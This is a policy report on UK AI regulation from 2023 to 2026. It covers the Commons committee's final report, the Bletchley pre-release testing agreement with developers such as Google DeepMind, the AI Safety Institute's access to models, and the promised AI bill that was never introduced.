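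If Munby's answer was right, the case for new powers was weaker than the committee had supposed. But MPs could not check her conclusion, because she said only that it might become appropriate to share more details at some point. In February 2024, Clark welcomed the government's work on regulatory gaps in a statement republished on the website Wired-Gov.

### The promised bill, 2024 to 2026

The committee published its final report on 28 May 2024, days after Sunak called a general election. There was no time left for the bill it had wanted. The report instead said the next government should "stand ready to introduce new AI-specific legislation" (quoted by Wiggin) in case regulators, existing law and companies' voluntary commitments proved insufficient.

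The committee also wanted ministers to set out the criteria that would trigger a decision to legislate. One criterion might be a model reaching a certain score in tests of its abilities. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the government would then report every quarter on whether developments had met the criteria. The committee was asking for less than in 2023, but a government that accepted the recommendation would have to explain what it was waiting for if it delayed legislation.

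Labour won the election in July 2024. On 26 July, Peter Kyle, the new technology secretary, said the government remained committed to AI legislation, according to PoliticsHome's *The stakes are too high for the AI Bill* (2025). The government replied to the final report on 10 January 2025. It agreed that the UK needed AI-specific legislation and promised to consult on proposals shortly, as the technology law society SCL reported in *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025).

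According to Wiggin, the proposed law would be "highly targeted" and place binding requirements on "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI systems". This went further than the minimum bill of 2023, because the duties would fall on companies, presumably including Google, rather than on regulators. It also partly addressed the committee's worry about established firms, because a small developer would face no new costs unless it built one of the most powerful systems.

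The plan then slowed. On 3 December 2025 Liz Kendall, who had succeeded Kyle, told MPs that she did not expect a broad AI bill in the next session. The government would focus on specific problems such as protecting children online (Hersey, 2025, *UK govt more focused on specific legislation than an AI bill*). The King's Speech of 13 May 2026 contained no AI bill (IAPP, 2026; Lewis Silkin, 2026).

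Ministers said in a written answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, that data protection, competition and equality law already applied to AI, and that the "vast majority" of systems should be regulated at the point of use. This wording allows an exception for the most powerful models, which were the subject of the promise made in January 2025.

Parliament did pass narrower measures in the Crime and Policing Act 2026, which became law on 29 April. The Act allows ministers to make regulations against illegal AI-generated content and against the use of AI services, including chatbots, to commit certain serious offences. Ministers must report on their progress by 31 December 2026, according to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* (2026). These powers cover what people produce and do with AI, and do not require developers to test models before release.

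In September 2026 the MP Alex Sobel brought forward an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill to ban the development of AI far more capable than people. According to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026), the government refused to support the bill but was exploring narrower action on risks to national security. Bills from individual MPs rarely become law without government support.

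Ministers appear not to have introduced either the duty on regulators or the binding rules for leading developers by December 2026, more than three and a half years after the white paper. The committee had warned in 2023 that the country might have to wait until late 2025 for a law, but the wait lasted longer.

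## The May 2024 final report and the testing of models before release

When ministers declined to introduce an AI bill in November 2023, they pointed to the new AI Safety Institute as part of their alternative. The case for waiting therefore depended partly on whether the Institute could test powerful models before companies released them. The committee addressed this question in its final report, published on 28 May 2024. By then the committee had stopped using Google and DeepMind's evidence.

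### Where Google appears in the final report

The committee cited neither company's submission in the text or the footnotes. GAI0099 and GAI0100 appear only in the list of written evidence at the back, and Jen Gennai's name appears only in the list of witnesses. The committee mentioned Google elsewhere, but took its information about the company from public sources.

| Paragraph | What the committee wrote about Google or Google DeepMind |
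|---|---|
| 18 | Google had set targets to reduce its emissions and energy use |
| 79 | The Institute had recruited people with experience at Google DeepMind; a footnote describes Google's team of in-house hackers |
| 83 | Google DeepMind published its safety policies before the Bletchley Park summit |
| 84 (footnote) | Google and Google DeepMind were among the developers that agreed to testing |
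| 88 | Google DeepMind had reportedly allowed testing of Gemini before release |
| 96 | Google made voluntary commitments to the White House |
| 110 | Gemini is an example of a model that the EU's AI Act will cover |
| 153 | Google joined a pledge against AI content meant to deceive voters |
| 173 | Google kept its most advanced models proprietary |

The committee cited ten written submissions, none from a company that builds AI models. Five came from public bodies such as Ofcom and the Financial Conduct Authority, all with later reference numbers than Google's. The committee quoted only one of the three company witnesses who had testified together in February 2023, Hugh Milward of Microsoft, repeating his criticism of the EU.

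### The answers to the twelve challenges

The committee offered an answer to each of its twelve challenges and called the set a "starter for ten", meaning a first attempt. The table gives nine of the answers. The other three, on liability, unexplainable models and open source, need closer comparison with what the two companies had argued.

| Challenge | The committee's answer |
|---|---|
| Bias | Require independent tests before organisations deploy AI tools, and make developers and deployers publish figures on bias, as companies do on pay gaps |
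| Privacy | Regulators should publish detailed guidance and penalise or prohibit uses that break the rules |
| Misrepresentation | Regulators should penalise platforms that are slow to remove deepfakes aimed at the election, and hold their senior leaders personally liable |
| Access to data | The competition regulator should stop abuses of market power, and a National Data Bank could open public data to start-ups |
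| Access to compute | Ministers should explain how researchers and start-ups can use public supercomputers |
| Copyright | Developers should pay for past infringements and license material in future, and government should enforce this if talks fail |
| Employment | Government should review the effects on jobs and help workers retrain |
| International coordination | Countries should cooperate on safety without aiming for a global regime |
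| Existential risk | National security bodies should lead, while regulators concentrate on present harms |

The answer on copyright conflicted with Google's later request for freedom to mine text and data. Zoubin Ghahramani, a vice-president of research at Google DeepMind, had told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee in November 2023 that nobody could establish the copyright status of everything on the web. He favoured letting publishers opt out, which puts the work on them rather than on developers, who would have to do it under a licensing scheme.

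The MPs had quoted Google in 2023 in support of a British role in shaping global norms. In the final report, they wrote that harmonisation for its own sake should not be the goal and that differences between countries might simply reflect healthy competition, though Google stood to gain more if countries' rules matched.

DeepMind had proposed dividing liability according to the source of the harm and each actor's ability to comply. The committee answered that nobody who "uses AI to inflict harm" should escape the consequences, whether developer, deployer or intermediary. This settles little, because it mainly describes deliberate misuse. Courts and regulators need criteria like DeepMind's when the harm is unintended, such as when an agency unknowingly uses a biased recruitment tool. The committee asked the government and regulators to publish guidance on existing law, and to establish liability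 by statute "where appropriate".

Emran Mian, a senior official in the technology department, told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee on 8 November 2023 that firms usually settle liability by contract. But a small firm may not know how a large developer trained its model, he said, and then "liability can end up in the wrong place" (Q746). The committee's answer on bias would help that small firm more than its answer on liability, because the developer would have to disclose what it had done about bias in the training data.

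The committee concluded that regulators should accept that they cannot fully explain some models and should prioritise testing what the models produce. This was close to Google DeepMind's view, though the committee did not cite it. Ghahramani had told the Lords that someone who knew all of a model's hundreds of billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, would still not know how the finished product affected its users. He was more hopeful than the MPs that research could make models easier to interpret. Gennai had said only that explainability needed separate thought.

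Testing outputs is limited because testers see only the answers to questions they think of asking. A bank's model could treat ten thousand test applicants fairly and still fail on a combination of circumstances that nobody tried. Regulators who give up on full explanations also depend more on having access to a model and enough time to examine it.

The committee treated open source mainly as a question of competition. It wanted a market diverse enough to support both open and closed models, and took the investment in both as evidence that such a market existed. Ghahramani also rejected a strict choice between the two, but he was concerned about control. He said Google had released many open models, but that once a model is out in the open "people can do whatever they want with that". A company could instead give regulators access through a controlled connection to its own servers.

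The Internet Watch Foundation, which works to remove child abuse imagery from the internet, had asked for more oversight of open models before release because offenders were using them to make such images. The committee responded by asking ministers how they would resource the police and regulators. That seems inadequate, since the police cannot recall a model after its release, even if they arrest people who use it to make the images.

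### What the companies promised at Bletchley Park

Rishi Sunak first announced access to models in June 2023, at London Tech Week. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were "committed to give early or priority access to models for research and safety ...", the New Statesman reported. The wording was loose, because priority access could apply to a model already on sale. In October, Google DeepMind (2023) told the government that it was working with the Frontier AI Taskforce on "structured model access for selected researchers", which also left the timing open.

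The government turned the Taskforce into the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. It had given the Taskforce £100 million over two financial years and promised to keep up that level of funding until the end of the decade. The Institute examines whether advanced models have dangerous abilities, such as helping someone mount a cyber-attack or make a biological weapon. It is not a regulator, and it does not certify systems as safe or decide whether companies may release them.

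Google almost certainly wrote its submission about a year before the Institute existed, so it cannot show whether Google supported giving the Institute access. In later statements from the company, Demis Hassabis said he was excited to see the Institute launch, and Ghahramani told the Lords that having it assess the risk of models was "incredibly valuable".

The testing agreement dates from 2 November 2023, the second day of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists Google and Google DeepMind separately among the companies present, which explains why the committee later referred to nine developers but named ten.

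Accounts differ on how much the companies promised. The UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* (2023) described a plan to test models before and after release, with governments playing a role in ensuring that outside testing took place. The UK AI Safety Institute later wrote only that the companies had agreed "to collaborate on safety evaluations". Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit, gave the firmest account, telling the committee on 8 November that the companies would work with governments to test their next models for the most extreme risks before releasing them (Q659).

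Dawn Butler asked whether the developers had agreed to full access. Clifford replied that the agreement was not a law and in theory they could "renege and walk away from it tomorrow" (Q687), though he thought they had entered it in good faith. Officials were still negotiating detailed terms with the three laboratories that had promised access in June. The documents were complex because they had to protect commercial secrets, intellectual property and security.

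Clifford also said that the Institute's testers needed access to a model in at least the form that the public would get. If a company planned to offer only a chatbot, testers could use the chatbot. If customers would be able to fine-tune the model, meaning train it further on their own data, testers had to be able to do the same, because further training can give a model new abilities. If the company planned to publish the model itself, testers needed the whole model. The Institute was not asking for the weights, the numbers that make up a model, and the companies would not use its test questions in future versions of their models.

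Testing a model in its public form is a sensible way to judge a product, but it is less useful for assessing the risks of theft. Someone who stole the weights could remove the safeguards that the chatbot's users and testers had encountered.

### The reports that access was failing

The Institute announced on 5 February 2024 that it had begun testing models. techUK's *Third Progress Report Towards Ambitions of the AI Safety Institute* (2024) described this as pre-deployment testing. The companies' frustrations became public within days, when the Financial Times reported that developers wanted to know how long the tests would take and what would happen if the Institute found a fault. Gale (2024) relayed the newspaper's report in *AI firms 'want clarity from UK over tests'*.

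The government replied that it would share findings with developers and expected them to act on any risks before launch, according to MSPoweruser's *Tech giants like Microsoft, OpenAI want clearer rules for AI models*. Google DeepMind confirmed it was working with the Institute, while OpenAI and Meta declined to comment.

On 17 April, Michelle Donelan did not tell the Commons which models the Institute would test before release. Two days later, Politico published *Rishi Sunak struggles to implement his 'landmark' AI testing deal*. The committee summarised the article as reporting that only Google DeepMind had allowed pre-release testing, of its Gemini model, and that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had yet to grant access to unreleased models. That report is compatible with the account of pre-deployment testing in February, because testing Gemini alone would have made the account true. The results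 the Institute published in May covered five models, all already public.

The committee said that the Institute's reported difficulty in getting access to models was, "if accurate, a major concern", and would undermine both its mission and its ability to build public trust. The committee asked the government to list the models that the Institute had tested before release, with a summary of the findings and any changes that developers had made or refused to make. It also asked which models the Institute had been unable to access. If any developer had refused access, the committee wanted the government to name it and give the developer's reasons.

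The conditional wording was necessary because the committee relied on only one press report and a minister's failure to give details. It had held its last hearing in December 2023, four months before Politico's story, and had not questioned any of the four companies in that story about access. It also wrote that a refusal would "contravene" the reported Bletchley agreement, which is a strong word given that Clifford had said any company could abandon the terms.

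The press report was favourable to Google because it identified Google DeepMind as the exception. But the committee did not say which version of Gemini the Institute had tested, how long the testing took or whether Google had changed anything as a result. The committee's recommendation would have revealed most of those details.

In November 2024, officials said the Institute had tested 16 models in its first year (Hersey, 2024, *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year*). That total does not show how many of the tests took place before release. The Institute wanted to work with more companies, which the promised legislation would make easier.

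### Should access be compulsory?

The timing of a test determines what a developer can do about a bad result. If the Institute finds before release that a model can guide a novice through a difficult step in making a pathogen, the developer can retrain the model, add safeguards or delay the launch. If the model is already public but runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can still change it, although some users may already have the instructions. If the developer has published the weights, it can do almost nothing, because other people hold copies. Clifford told MPs that opponents of open release call this "irreversible proliferation" (Q666).

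Clifford said government should be involved because companies lack national security bodies' knowledge of extreme cyber and biological threats, and because competition discourages long testing. OpenAI spent six months testing GPT-4 when it had no significant rival in chatbots, but he expected the company to face very strong pressure to release its successor early. Google DeepMind's 2023 response to the government acknowledged that frontier models might pose risks before deployment, which supports giving testers access even earlier, while a company is still using a model internally.

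The main problem for developers is open-ended delay. A company that waits three months for the Institute to test its model may lose customers to a rival that launches first, even if the testers find nothing. Giving the Institute access also exposes an unreleased product to outsiders and creates another place from which someone could steal it. Google has asked ministers to intervene where harm occurs, but compulsory testing would come before any harm. Sunak objected to early legislation for a different reason, saying "You need to know exactly what you're legislating for" in DatacenterDynamics' *AI Safety Institute will work with others round the world, says Sunak*.

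A statute could limit delay by setting a deadline, perhaps thirty days, after which the company could launch even if the testers had not finished. It would also treat competitors alike. Under a voluntary scheme, a company that cooperates takes on a burden that its rivals can avoid. If Politico was right, Google DeepMind was in that position in spring 2024, and a legal duty on all four companies would have helped it.

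Sunak's objection, like Donelan's point about timing, has little force against a duty to give testers access, because Parliament would not need to predict a model's abilities. The duty would not have to burden small firms either, which was Katherine Fletcher's worry at the November hearing. Clifford told her that the models in question cost hundreds of millions of dollars to build (Q744). The risk of leaks is harder to answer, because withholding the weights reduces it but also limits what testers can find. Compulsory access would not by itself stop a dangerous release, because the developer would still decide whether to release the model unless Parliament gave someone the power to block it.

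### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the 2025 memorandum

Google's reputation as the cooperative company suffered the following year. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card and published one about three weeks later. Google said the card had not yet appeared because the first release was experimental. But members of the public were already using the model and still needed the information.

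On 29 August, the campaign group PauseAI UK released a letter from 60 British parliamentarians, including the digital rights campaigner Baroness Kidron and the former defence secretary Des Browne. They wrote that releasing the model without details of its safety testing "sets a dangerous precedent", and asked Google to clarify its commitment. A Google DeepMind spokesperson told TIME magazine that the company had shared the model with the Institute, by then renamed the AI Security Institute. But TIME confirmed that Google had not shared it before release, according to *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge*, a forum post about the magazine's report.

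At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google and 15 other developers had promised to be appropriately transparent with outsiders, including governments, about how they kept frontier models safe. The late model card is relevant to that promise, although the word "appropriately" gives companies plenty of discretion. Google's late sharing of the model is relevant to the Bletchley agreement. Google fell short of that agreement as Clifford described it, because testing was supposed to come before release. The Institute described the agreement more loosely, so that a company that handed over its model after release was still collaborating on evaluations.

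Google said it had given the Institute early access to its next major model, Gemini 3, which it launched in November 2025. In December, the government and Google DeepMind agreed a memorandum of understanding that covered scientific research and public services as well as safety. Google DeepMind also agreed to do joint safety research with the Institute, including work on monitoring the reasoning that models write out before they answer, and to share models and data for this work. This could help the Institute design better tests, but Google can still decide whether to give the Institute access to a model before launch, because the government has not introduced the binding requirements that ministers had promised.
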